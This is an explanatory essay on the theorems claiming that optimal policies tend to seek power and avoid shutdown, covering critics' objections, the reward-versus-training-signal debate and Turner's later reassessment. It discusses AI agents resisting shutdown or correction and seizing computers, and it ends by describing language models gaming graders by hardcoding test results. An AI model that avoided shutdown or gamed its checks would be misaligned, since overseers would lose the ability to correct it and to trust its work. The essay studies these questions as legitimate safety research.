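The difference can reverse the result. Suppose the five states (start, junction, shutdown, A and B) have the rewards 100, 99, 97, 93 and 0 in some order, and the discount rate is 0.5. The agent collects the starting state's reward whatever it does. After that, shutting down is worth the reward for shutdown, and continuing is worth the average of the junction's reward and the better of A and B. Shutting down is best in 70 of the 120 possible orders. Most of the rewards are high, so an agent that continues gains little from choosing between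 A and B and risks passing through the one very bad state.

If the agent can also wait at the junction forever, the missing counterpart exists, because swapping shutdown and the junction turns "stay in shutdown" into "stay at the junction". Proposition 6.9 then applies at every discount rate, and shutting down is best in 60 of the 120 versions. If the agent cannot wait but maximises average reward, the single step through the junction doesn't affect the average, and shutting down is best in 40 versions.

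The results about long-run options ignore everything that happens on the way, so they need much less symmetry and apply to many more environments. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms. Its long-run options form three matching groups, one per room. For any given room, the other two contain a copy of its options, so for most reward functions the best place to end up is in one of those two.

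Theorem 6.13 is limited to average reward, which gives the distant future full weight. POWER changes smoothly with the discount rate, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER at the limit of 1, it also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left proving a corresponding result for the probability that an action is optimal to future work.

Theorem 6.13 also concerns where an agent ends up, and an agent can often reach the same place by more than one route. For example, the traveller goes straight to the station and skips the inn because the inn, though it has more POWER for most distributions, is usually a detour. The two kinds of result agree when each action leads to a separate set of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. For most reward functions, the action that leads to the larger set is then at least as good and leads to at least as much POWER.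 Turner and colleagues think such choices are fairly common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

### From terminal states to shutdown and Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 applies to any state where an agent can stay forever, and most such states have nothing to do with shutdown. For example, a robot could stay forever in the exact centre of a room. By the corollary, a robot that maximises average reward will tend not to settle there, because for most reward functions somewhere else is better. But it may still cross the centre any number of times, since it can leave.

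A terminal state is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter it. If a modeller represents shutdown as a terminal state, and the agent can reach other states where it could stay, then for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids shutdown entirely. Omohundro made the same point about the chess robot, but he considered only the goal of playing chess, while the theorem counts over all the ways to assign the rewards.

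The paper applies this to Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules of movement but discard its score, so a reward function can assign any number to any screen. They consider a position in which a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately if he goes left, and treat his death as a terminal "game over" state that shows the final arrangement of the screen. If he goes another way, he can still reach thousands of long-run options.

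Going left is best under some reward functions, such as one that rewards only that "game over" screen. For each of them, we can swap that screen's reward with the reward of another state where the game can stay forever, but which Pac-Man can reach only by surviving the current move. Going left is no longer best under the resulting reward function. So if the ghosts move predictably, an agent that maximises average reward doesn't go left under most reward functions.

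The conclusion is about dying immediately. The final screen depends on where and when Pac-Man dies, so he can still reach other "game over" screens by staying alive. An optimal player might avoid dying now in order to reach a later death with a higher reward. This is still a preference for keeping options open, but it is quite different from a general desire to survive.

Turner and colleagues also discuss a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase can't be undone, so it reduces what the robot can do later. Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies therefore tend not to break it straight away. They wrote "suggests" because whether the proposition applies depends on the details of the room. The example returns to Turner's original question of why protecting an agent's ability to pursue random goals also seemed to protect vases.

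### How large is the majority?

The 2021 theorems guarantee their result for only half of the untied versions of a reward function, even where the real share is much larger. Turner and colleagues expected power-seeking incentives to be stronger in complicated environments, because these environments offer many more ways to exchange one set of options for part of another. They left open whether a million such exchanges would guarantee a larger share than one does.

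The follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), answers that they would. It proves that, in a toy environment, avoiding a particular terminal state maximises average reward for at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit, where the earlier theorem had guaranteed half.

The four steps above also work when the agent could stay in any of three other states. If a reward function makes the terminal state strictly best, swapping that state's reward with each alternative's in turn produces three new functions. Each has its highest reward in a different state, so all three are distinct. For every version that favours the terminal state, at least three therefore favour avoiding it. With n alternatives, at least n/(n + 1) of the versions favour avoiding it. The follow-up mentions the possibility that only one in a million reward functions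 makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These fractions depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. If B in the first example becomes two states that differ only in the colour of a wall, the share of versions that favour continuing rises from two-thirds to three-quarters, though most people wouldn't say the agent had gained any power. The larger fractions therefore describe a particular model, and using them as estimates for a real agent requires a further argument.

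### What the paper does not prove

Turner and colleagues listed many of the limits of their results. The theorems cover environments with a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Many real tasks are only partially observable, so the agent has to act without seeing everything that matters. The theorems also cover only optimal policies, and in complicated environments even learned policies that outperform people are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to learned policies because researchers are trying to make those policies more nearly optimal, but they did not prove this. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), leaves learned policies to the chapter after the one on these results.

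Another limit is that the comparison with a vote gives every version of a reward function equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some versions than others, as the paper's third footnote acknowledges. Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of 5 for a clean kitchen, 1 for a dirty one and 0 for a flooded one. The orbit contains six versions of this reward function, and in two of them flooding the kitchen earns the most. Each of those two counts as much as the one the designer wrote.

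In the 2021 version, Turner and colleagues dropped the assumption of independent and identically distributed rewards, so they could start from any reward function, including realistic ones in which similar states have similar rewards. But the theorem is about a function's orbit as a whole, and most members of a realistic function's orbit are unrealistic, because shuffling rewards among states usually destroys that similarity. In their discussion, they wrote that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions of the theorems. They added that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify good reward functions, although doing so may be hard.

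The theorems also don't establish that anyone else loses power. They concern one agent in a fixed environment, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand formally if, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others. They cited experiments in which a game-playing agent became hostile when minimising a human player's empowerment and helpful when maximising it. Those experiments show that disempowering people would be harmful, but not whether power-seeking agents would do it. The expectation from version 6 about accumulating resources at others' expense is still only a conjecture in the accepted paper.

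The plainest caution is in the conclusion, which states that the results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The discussion makes a bolder claim about an intelligent agent in the real world whose designers try to deactivate it when it misbehaves. It warns that average-optimal agents would generally prevent deactivation if they physically could. That follows from the theorems only if the real situation resembles a finite MDP with the right symmetries, and if "generally" means "for at least half of the shuffled reward functions". The ordinary meaning of "generally" would make the claim much stronger.

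The title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, includes none of these cautions. It is accurate if the symmetries that the theorems require are present and if "tend to" has the technical meaning Turner gives it in the dissertation, where optimal policies tend to take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract is more careful. It describes "certain environmental symmetries" as sufficient, and it limits the claim about larger sets of terminal states to agents that maximise average reward. But it doesn't mention full observability or finite environments, and it doesn't explain that "most reward functions" refers to a count of shuffled versions of a reward function. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean most of the goals that people might give an AI system.

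The abstract opens with a disagreement about intelligent agents and then presents theorems about optimal policies. Turner and colleagues connect the two by treating an optimal policy as a reasonable formal stand-in for a highly intelligent agent. In a footnote at this point in a later revision, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces in part, they say they assume that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They write that this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and untrue in others.

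## Which environments the theorems cover

Ofer Givoli, who had also given feedback on the first version of the 2019 post, was the paper's most persistent critic before NeurIPS accepted it. In 2021, after spending more than 40 hours on successive versions, Givoli wrote on the forum that version 7 gave no simple description of the environments it covered. A reader had to work through about 19 definitions and several theorems to find out which environments have the symmetries that Turner and colleagues require. Givoli also asked why it was useful to prove things about that particular set of environments.

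Turner disagreed strongly with nearly all of this, comparing the theorems to a hammer whose owner already uses it and knows it works. Turner reported being able to apply them to almost any environment that came to mind, including Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe, a room with a vase, and SafeLife, a game for testing side effects, although SafeLife required "a bit of squinting". This is good evidence that the theorems help Turner think, but others can't use it to determine where the theorems hold. The two made more progress when they argued about particular cases.

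### A one-way street

Givoli described a car on a one-way street. At each place the car can stay or drive on, but it can never go back, and the last place represents shutdown. With five places, uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, the numbers are:

| Place | POWER | Share of reward functions for which driving on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
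| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1/2 | none (the car must stay) |

Staying always preserves more POWER, but at the first three places most reward functions favour driving on. Givoli accepted that the theorems have exceptions, but wanted to know which condition the street violated.

Turner replied that most reward functions still make it best to stop somewhere before the last place, so most optimal agents avoid shutdown. But he conceded that the paper should have stated the general principle that when two actions lead to sets of long-run options that don't overlap, the action with the larger set tends to be optimal. The principle doesn't apply to the street, where the sets overlap because a car that stays where it is can still reach every place further on. The sets also overlap in the choice between the inn and the station, so it doesn't apply there either.

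Survival doesn't always meet the condition, though Turner also said that it does so automatically because a dead agent can't do anything else. An agent that survives now can usually die later, and if both deaths lead to the same final state, the sets overlap, as *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* already warned in its discussion of Pac-Man. The result about terminal states avoids this problem by comparing where agents end up rather than what they do next.

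Adam Shimi, another forum member, agreed that the paper contained no formal statement of the whole class of environments, but thought the class was easy to describe. It was roughly those in which some action allows more long-run behaviours than another action available in the same state. Shimi found this description intuitive and thought it covered many real situations in which people worry about power. But the one-way street fits it too. Shimi's summary leaves out the condition about overlap, so it is correct about which action keeps more POWER, but not about which action most goals favour.

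### The vase

In version 7 of the paper, Turner and colleagues suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase. Givoli answered that an agent with no preference about the vase has no reason to avoid breaking it. If a reward function does favour an intact vase, swapping the rewards of each intact state and its broken counterpart produces a function that favours a broken one. Functions that protect the vase therefore can't outnumber those that break it.

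Turner at first called this factually wrong, then saw the point and said the original claim had been underspecified. In his corrected version, most agents won't break the vase *immediately*. Givoli thought the same swap refuted that version too, and they did not reach agreement.

A small example shows the difference between the two claims. A robot carries a vase through a hall into a kitchen, where it stays. It can break the vase now or at any later step. After the first move there are four possible states (hall or kitchen, vase intact or broken). Their rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, which gives 24 versions, and the discount rate is 0.9. Breaking the vase at once is best only in the 6 versions where a broken vase brings more reward in both rooms. But the vase ends up broken in all 12 versions where a broken vase brings more reward in the kitchen.

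Turner was therefore right about the first move, and Givoli was right about the vase's eventual fate. Givoli's swap also proves Turner's narrower claim, provided the room works the same way with or without the vase. If breaking the vase now is strictly better than waiting, then after the swap waiting is strictly better, at any discount rate. At least as many reward functions therefore favor waiting as favor breaking the vase now. Some of the robots that wait, however, do so only so that they can break it later.

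### Pac-Man with a random ghost

Givoli's most technical objection concerned randomness in the environment. Suppose the state in Pac-Man includes the ghosts' positions, and at least one ghost always moves at random. If Pac-Man dies now, the game stays on one final screen forever, so this long-run option spends all its time in a single state. If he survives the move, no policy can guarantee a particular final screen, because he can't control where the random ghost will be.

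The theorems require the other options to include an exact copy of the first, made by swapping states. Swapping states can move a 100% probability from one screen to another, but it can't divide that probability among several screens. The results about long-run options therefore don't apply to Pac-Man unless the ghosts are predictable, and the paper's conclusion about the game depends on that assumption.

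The conclusion itself can fail too. Suppose dying now leads to one final screen, and surviving lets Pac-Man aim for either of two others. He reaches the one he aims for 60% of the time and otherwise ends up at the other. The three screens have rewards of 5, 4 and 0 in some order. If dying now brings 4, aiming for the 5 brings only 3 on average, so he should die. Dying now is best in four of the six possible orders, compared with only two if he could always reach the screen he aimed for.

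Givoli asked for an example in which every transition is random and the main claim still applies. Turner's next replies were about the vase, but such environments exist. In one, a guest chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a casino where a fair coin toss decides, every minute, which of two tables the guest sits at. The right door leads to an identical casino, from which the guest can move on to a third and stay there. Whichever casino the guest stays in, they spend half their time at each of its two tables in the long run. The options behind the right door therefore contain a copy of the one behind the left, and the theorem applies. If the coins behind the right door land heads 51% of the time, there is no exact copy and the theorem no longer applies, although the guest's situation has hardly changed.

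### Self-preservation and Bostrom's other goals

Givoli also thought it was a misconception that the paper formalizes the instrumental convergence thesis. In Givoli's reading, the paper addresses only one convergent goal, self-preservation, in the form of avoiding terminal states. Version 2 contained a theorem described as showing that farsighted optimal agents "will usually acquire resources", but by version 7 this had become a conjecture. Shimi agreed that the paper didn't discuss the different convergent goals, but pointed out that it presented power-seeking as a special case of the thesis.

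Givoli's description is slightly too narrow, since the results about keeping options open also cover choices in which nobody dies. But Bostrom listed five goals, and the framework can hardly represent some of the others. The reward function isn't part of the environment, so nobody can change the agent's goal, and the agent gains nothing from better cognition because it already acts optimally.

### Adding a record of past actions

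Before version 7 appeared, Givoli had raised a different problem, that POWER depends on how we describe the environment. For example, a robot that can move left, move right or switch itself off returns to its starting state after a step left and a step right. If we add a log of all its past actions to the state, the same two steps lead to a new state, and no state ever recurs. The states then form a tree in which every state leads to one new state per action. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, all states in this tree have the same POWER, because their futures have the same shape.

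Being switched off makes no difference either, as long as the log goes on recording commands that the robot can't carry out. With three actions and ten steps, each first action leads to 3⁹, or 19,683, complete records, including the action of switching off. No first action is optimal for more reward functions than another. (A tree that goes on forever has infinitely many states, so it falls outside the theorems. If we stop it after ten steps, the states at any given depth still have equal POWER.)

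Turner accepted the mathematics but not Givoli's conclusion. Reward functions for the original robot do not depend on the log. In the larger model, they make the same actions optimal as before, so most of them still favour avoiding shutdown. The tendency disappears only when we count every reward function over the larger set of states. Many of these reward a particular sequence of actions for its own sake. Turner cited examples from Shah, such as a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Real goals have far more structure, so Turner still expected to see instrumental convergence in practice.

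Givoli replied that a security camera's recordings, if they are part of the state, serve the same purpose as a log, and so does any other detail from which someone could work out what the agent did. It seemed absurd to Givoli that adding a small record, with no effect on anything else, could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner found the camera example interesting but answered that a camera differs from the imaginary log because a destroyed robot can no longer influence what the camera records.

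Turner's distinction is sound, but the problem remains. The log doesn't change what the robot can do in its room, yet it reverses the conclusion about most reward functions. So a claim about "most" goals depends both on how the world works and on which details of the world we allow goals to refer to.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, began *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* with Givoli's worry that POWER depends on arbitrary design choices. Turner argued that the agent's way of encoding states and actions determines the model, so the model is not a matter of opinion. Someone might propose, for example, that the red ghost's "game over" corresponds to 5 googolplex different states. Turner replied that this is a false claim about the encoding. If it were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately, since dying would give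 it so many choices. This is a good answer when we know the encoding, but we can't apply the theorems until we do.

### A chatbot whose states are text

In the same debate, Givoli gave an example much closer to today's AI systems, a salesperson chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. If the text can keep growing after the customer closes the browser window, every state has equal POWER. Turner agreed but saw no problem, because the chatbot in this model can't gain or lose the ability to write text, so there is nothing that most goals would favour.

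Givoli objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, take control of computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that nothing is more capable than an optimal policy, and that optimal policies in this model have no particular tendencies.

Givoli and Turner had been thinking of different models. Givoli explained that he meant the state to include the position of every atom in a world like Earth, where the chatbot's text appears as if by magic. Turner replied that if the chatbot's past messages still determine the state, and nothing can stop new ones from appearing, the structure is the same as in a model that contains only strings. We could replace every description of the world with the list of messages that produced it, and the tree wouldn't change. If most reward functions favoured taking over the world, most would also have to favour certain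 strings in the strings-only model, a conclusion Turner called absurd.

The remaining disagreement was about the word "convergence". Givoli was considering one goal, maximising the customer's payments, for which the best message might well be one that seizes computers and prevents interference. Turner was counting over all reward functions, where every such goal has counterparts that favour other messages, so both claims can be true. Givoli wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, with simpler goals counting for more. Turner accepted that one could define POWER using such a weighting, but doubted that it would produce convergence here.

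A language model that writes one word at a time closely fits the text-only model. Each new word produces a text that hasn't occurred before in the conversation, and each choice leaves the same number of continuations. So the theorems give no reason to expect that most reward functions favour manipulation. They don't show that a language model is safe either, since its particular goal might favour manipulation.

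A small change to the setup alters the result. Suppose the language model can write a marker that ends its reply, and replies have a maximum length. Each finished reply is then a terminal state, and most reward functions make it best not to finish immediately, because continuing keeps many more finished replies within reach. This would be a tendency to write longer replies, which has little to do with power over people.

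To draw conclusions about such power, a modeller would have to include computers, accounts and people in the state, along with ways for the system to lose access to them. A language model that runs code or uses a browser is closer to this case, but it observes only part of the world and chance affects much of what happens, so the exact symmetries would be hard to find.

In another post as TurnTrout, Turner warned against concluding that an AI will harm humans just because the AI is smart and humans exist. Turner thought this conclusion was usually but not necessarily true, because the danger from seeking power also depends on the structure of the agent's environment.

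### An environment without parts

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a related criticism in a review he left in the comments on the 2019 post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He thought the post was excellent and its notion of power basically correct, but said it treated the environment as a black box and so didn't explain which features of a world make instrumental convergence happen.

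Wentworth blamed the use of unstructured MDPs, which treat each state of the whole world as a single item with no parts. A room with ten light switches, for example, has 1,024 states, and nothing in an unstructured MDP shows which of them differ by only one switch. The MDP therefore can't represent an action as changing a small part of the world. This makes it hard to describe resources, agents that compete for them, or what an agent controls.

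As an alternative, Wentworth suggested a network of separate variables that influence one another, some of which are the agent's decisions. In a real-time strategy game, players can build, move and destroy many things, but over a long period mostly a few resource counts matter. More generally, the distant parts of a world may depend on only a few of the variables near an agent. Agents that want to influence anything far away will then compete for those variables. This would explain why certain things become resources, and we could check whether a world has this kind of dependence without mentioning agents.

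Turner replied "You're right" and compared the theorems to the Sylow theorems, which let mathematicians infer facts about a group's internal structure from the number of its elements. (A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the rotations of a cube.) The Sylow theorems are useful even when we don't know that number. Similarly, we can use the power-seeking theorems to work out what would follow if an environment's graph had certain properties, even if we can't draw the graph. Turner liked that POWER doesn't depend on how we divide a state into features, but agreed that a more detailed theory probably should. Such a theory might predict which goals lead agents to seek which resources.

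The comparison is fair, but mathematicians can often count the elements of a group, whereas nobody can write down the graph of a realistic environment. Wentworth's criticism and Givoli's first objection are therefore much the same. Both critics wanted a feature that people could recognise in a real situation before doing the mathematics.

### What changed after version 7

Several of these points appear in the text as Turner and colleagues later revised it.

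| Point | Version 7 | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Vase | policies tend to avoid breaking it | policies tend to avoid *immediately* breaking it |
| Turner's general principle | missing | included, as a "fork in the road" between two separate sets of long-run options |
| Chance | not among the stated limits | irregular randomness can make the similarity condition hard to meet |
| Long-run results | for "Blackwell optimal" policies | for policies that maximise average reward |
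| Pac-Man | a proof, with no condition on the ghosts | the same |
| Gathering resources | a conjecture | the same |

Turner and colleagues conceded the main point of Givoli's Pac-Man example in the sentence about irregular randomness, and they added "almost similar" sets of options to their list of future work. The casinos with slightly biased coins are an example. But Turner and colleagues didn't mention the problem where they discuss Pac-Man, so a reader of that passage could still think the result holds however the ghosts move.

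The change from "Blackwell optimal" to average reward also matters. A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1, so rewards along the way still break ties between equally good final outcomes. Suppose an agent can shut down at once or pass through a junction to state A and stay there. Three of the four states (start, junction, shutdown and A) have a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. If the 0 is at the start, the choices are equally good. If it is at shutdown, going to A is better. If it is at A or the junction, shutting down is better, because the agent avoids the state with no reward. Shutting down is therefore better in two cases and going to A in one. With average reward, the single step through the junction makes no difference, so each choice is better in one case, as the revised result allows.

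## Reward as a goal and reward as a training signal

Even in an environment that meets all the conditions of the theorems, the results concern optimal policies, while real AI systems come out of training. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over but didn't set out the steps. An argument that would get there looks roughly like this:

1. In this environment, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.
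2. Developers choose a reward function, and training changes the agent so that it earns more reward.
3. With enough training, the agent becomes nearly optimal for that reward function.
4. An agent that is nearly optimal overall acts as an optimal one would when someone tries to shut it down.
5. The developers' reward function is not one of the exceptions.
6. A very capable trained agent will therefore probably avoid shutdown.

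The theorems supply only the first premise. The claim that training raises reward is usually true, since otherwise developers would change the method. The claim about exceptions depends on which reward functions people actually write. The theorems don't settle that, because they count every shuffled version of a reward function equally.

An agent can be nearly optimal overall and still choose badly in a rare situation, so a high score is almost no evidence of how it acts there. Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit of reward per episode and faces possible shutdown in one episode in a million. If it always makes the wrong choice in those episodes, it still earns 99.9999% of the possible reward.

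People usually fill this gap by assuming that the reward function is the agent's goal. If the agent is trying to get reward, it will also try to get it in situations that were rare or absent in training. Turner later rejected this assumption.

### What one training step does

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards and is adjusted accordingly. The policy is typically a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called weights, turn a description of the current state into a probability for each action. In one of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, the agent takes action a in state s and goes on to collect a total reward G. The training program then changes the weights θ (theta) as follows:

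θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The step size α is a small number the developers choose. The reward appears only as a multiplier. A reward of 2 changes the weights twice as much as a reward of 1, a reward of 0 doesn't change them, and a negative reward makes the action less likely. Methods such as PPO, which developers have often used on language models, replace G with an estimate of how much better the result was than expected, but reward still acts by scaling the change.

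This formula doesn't require the network to represent reward. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and it keeps behaving as before if the developers stop calculating rewards after training.

A very small network shows what can happen. An agent in a corridor can walk left or right, and a coin lies at one end. Reaching the coin earns 1 and going the other way earns 0. The agent sees the coin only dimly, as a signal c that is +0.5 when the coin is on the right and −0.5 when it is on the left. The probability that it walks right is

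1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = v × c + w.

The weight v controls how strongly the agent follows the coin, and w is its tendency to walk right regardless of where the coin is. Both start at 0. The coin is on the right throughout training.

At first the agent walks right half the time. The first time it walks right, it earns 1, and with a step size of 1 the update adds 0.5 to w and 0.25 to v. When it walks left, it earns 0 and w and v don't change. Every later update also moves w twice as far as v, because the coin signal is only half as strong. By the time w reaches 4, v is 2, so z is 5 and the agent walks right 99.3% of the time, collecting almost all the available reward.

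If someone then moves the coin to the left, z falls only to 3, and the agent walks away from the coin 95.3% of the time. The agent received reward for reaching coins during training, but it mostly learned to walk right.

This has happened in much larger networks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for.

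In the training corridor, always walking right and always walking to the coin are both optimal policies. They lead to different behaviour only in situations that training left out. Similarly, if no training episode offers the agent a choice about being shut down, reward never directly reinforces or discourages that choice, and what the agent does when it faces one depends on how the network generalises from other situations.

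### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Turner made the general argument in his July 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He argues that reward is a tool that shapes the network, or in his image chisels grooves into it, rather than a measure of how good outcomes are from the agent's point of view. He also predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself above other things.

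Turner called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A person rewarded for eating pizza would fit this definition if they reliably chose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing just before, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button causes these changes. Turner asked why it would then want to seize the button, since training had strengthened its tendency to deal with trash but never a tendency to seek button presses.

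One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for animals that leave many descendants, yet most people don't make that their aim. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the only rewarded object in training is also the only red one, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward.

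Turner also gave an argument based on instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about clearing away trash can foresee that pressing its own button would make it care about buttons instead. Less trash would then end up in cans, so it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning applies to most goals a robot might have learned. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, pointed out in a footnote that such a robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its goals, which he described as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The worry about power therefore remains even if agents don't want reward, but it concerns whatever goals they have learned.

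The update formula is enough to establish the essay's conceptual part, since reward can shape a network that has no notion of reward, but it doesn't establish the prediction. If a network does contain something like "do what will score well", and this leads to rewarded actions, the update strengthens it just as it strengthened the tendency to walk right.

In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner compared them to the thought that putting trash away will make the wall blue, which nobody expects a robot to have just because it works in a blue room. Turner has since withdrawn this argument for language models, because they have already learned about reward from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins.

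### How Turner's view changed

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had objected to the focus on optimal policies well before the essay, in a forum exchange with Turner. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for a human being would presumably involve being born with enormous knowledge, which doesn't help anyone predict what people do. In Ngo's view, an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power and would be more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Ngo also knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but was still confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it very well, would not take over the world.

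Turner replied that physicists start with simple models, such as a spherical cow, and then ask which differences from reality matter. Ngo answered that some simplifications change what the model describes. For example, a model that makes the cow infinitely heavy predicts that it will swallow a hill instead of rolling down it.

Turner then tried to make the argument without assuming that the agent is exactly optimal. We can be sure that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won't let a weak player checkmate him in two moves, even though we can't predict how he will open the game. Similarly, if we can see that staying on serves most goals better than shutting down, a very intelligent agent can see it too.

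This is a good argument about an agent that is trying to maximise its reward function, but Ngo was questioning whether training produces such an agent. Ngo suggested that the goals agents learn might be very different from the reward functions used to train them. For instance, it might be easy for neural networks to learn rules about how to act and hard for them to learn to plan for outcomes. They could then do well on almost any reward function without acquiring the instrumental goals that the theorems describe.

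Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been very right and that failing to listen had been a serious error that greatly reduced the impact of Turner's work.

Turner had already expressed some doubts before this admission, in the September 2021 interview on AXRP. He called maximising an objective an unnatural way to get the properties we want from a very powerful AI, and said that people aren't well described as maximisers either. He added that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's estimate of real-world AI risk. But his doubts were mainly about building maximisers. In the same interview, he still argued that nearly every real-world objective, including those a system learns for itself, would lead to very bad results if an agent competently maximised it.

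Nine months later, Turner (2022) went further than the accepted paper. In the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, submitted on 23 June 2022, he wrote that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most agent goals conflict with ours. His essay on reward followed within about a month. In it, he admitted that he had finished a doctorate on reinforcement learning while still believing that trained agents try to maximise reward.

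In January 2023, Turner and colleagues posted version 10 of the paper with disclaimers. This version added the footnote about trained agents' goals, which states an assumption that the version accepted by NeurIPS had left implicit. Turner thought the disclaimers made the paper "at least passable" on this point. They make the required assumption clearer but give no reason to accept it.

On 16 May 2023, Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner wrote that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do, and expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not already absorbed the essay on reward. In a similar note on a later post about the theorems, Turner said that the post confused utility, which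 ranks outcomes, with reward.

Turner did not retract any of the mathematics and remains proud of the first paper. In the note to Ngo, he wrote that the theorems still have interesting implications for an agent that chooses among plans using its own internal utility function. He also thinks the 2022 sequel, which drops the optimality requirement, might apply to realistic agents.

"Practically irrelevant" is therefore a judgement about how often the theorems' assumptions hold in AI systems, and it could be wrong for some systems.

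### Planning agents and guarantees of convergence

Some agents do have an explicit objective. A simple chess program looks several moves ahead, scores each resulting position and plays the move that leads to the best one. It uses its score function to choose every move, not as a training signal. If a programmer replaces the function, the program immediately starts pursuing something else. The theorems treat the score function as the goal, which is natural for a planner of this kind with a good enough model of the world.

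The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every possible course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Turner agreed that AIXI would maximise reward however much it harmed people, but thought it irrelevant in practice because no real training method produces anything like it. He was less sure about systems that combine learning with planning, and suspected that the important factor is how much of the agent's thinking is search done while it acts. He didn't expect a program to pursue reward just because it searches through possible moves and scores the results with a trained network. That seems right, since the network might score positions by something that only correlated with reward in training, as walking right did in the corridor.

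*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) cites the 2021 theorem among several reasons to think that extremely successful reward maximisation is itself a sign of bad outcomes for humanity. This claim is about what would happen if an agent maximised reward extremely well. Turner's essay disputes how likely training is to produce such an agent, so it doesn't refute the claim.

In the exchange with Ngo, Turner had also pointed out that some learning methods have been proven to eventually reach an optimal policy. If training is bound to end at an optimal policy, it seems sensible to study such policies. But these proofs cover "tabular" methods, which store a separate number for every state or for every action in every state, and Turner conceded at the time that nobody uses them for serious tasks. Ngo added that almost none of the interesting guarantees hold when a neural network replaces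 the table.

The proofs for agents that learn by trial and error also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. In the game with candy and chocolate, a patient agent does best by waiting for the chocolate. But if it takes the candy from the first episode onwards, it never finds out about the chocolate, and each reward makes it more likely to take the candy again.

Turner used the example of cocaine. If learning guaranteed that people end up pursuing whatever is most rewarding, it would force them to cross the world to take the drug. But people can avoid trying cocaine, and an AI that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. This argument is convincing for a robot, but less so for a system that trains in simulation, where developers can restart it millions of times after actions that would destroy a robot. Even in simulation, no training run comes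 close to trying everything in a complicated environment.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent has a goal but don't require that goal to be the training reward. They define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. In the corridor, both "reach the coin" and "go right" would belong to it. They assume that the agent learns some goal from this set, and consider its choice between shutting down and avoiding shutdown. Under some further simplifying assumptions, they find that incentives to seek power are still likely.

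This answers part of Turner's objection, because an agent can pursue something that only correlated with reward and still fall within their result. It doesn't answer Ngo's suggestion that training might produce agents that follow rules about actions without pursuing outcomes at all. The corridor network is an extreme example of such an agent. "Go right" describes what it does, but it has no plan and would not step around an obstacle.

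### Do language models pursue the approval of their graders?

Whether trained systems pursue reward is partly an empirical question, and most of the newer evidence comes from language models. Developers train these models with automated graders, which score the models' answers, for example by running tests on their code. Models have often found ways to score well without doing what was asked, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. Many people call this reward hacking and have asked Turner whether it refutes the 2022 essay.

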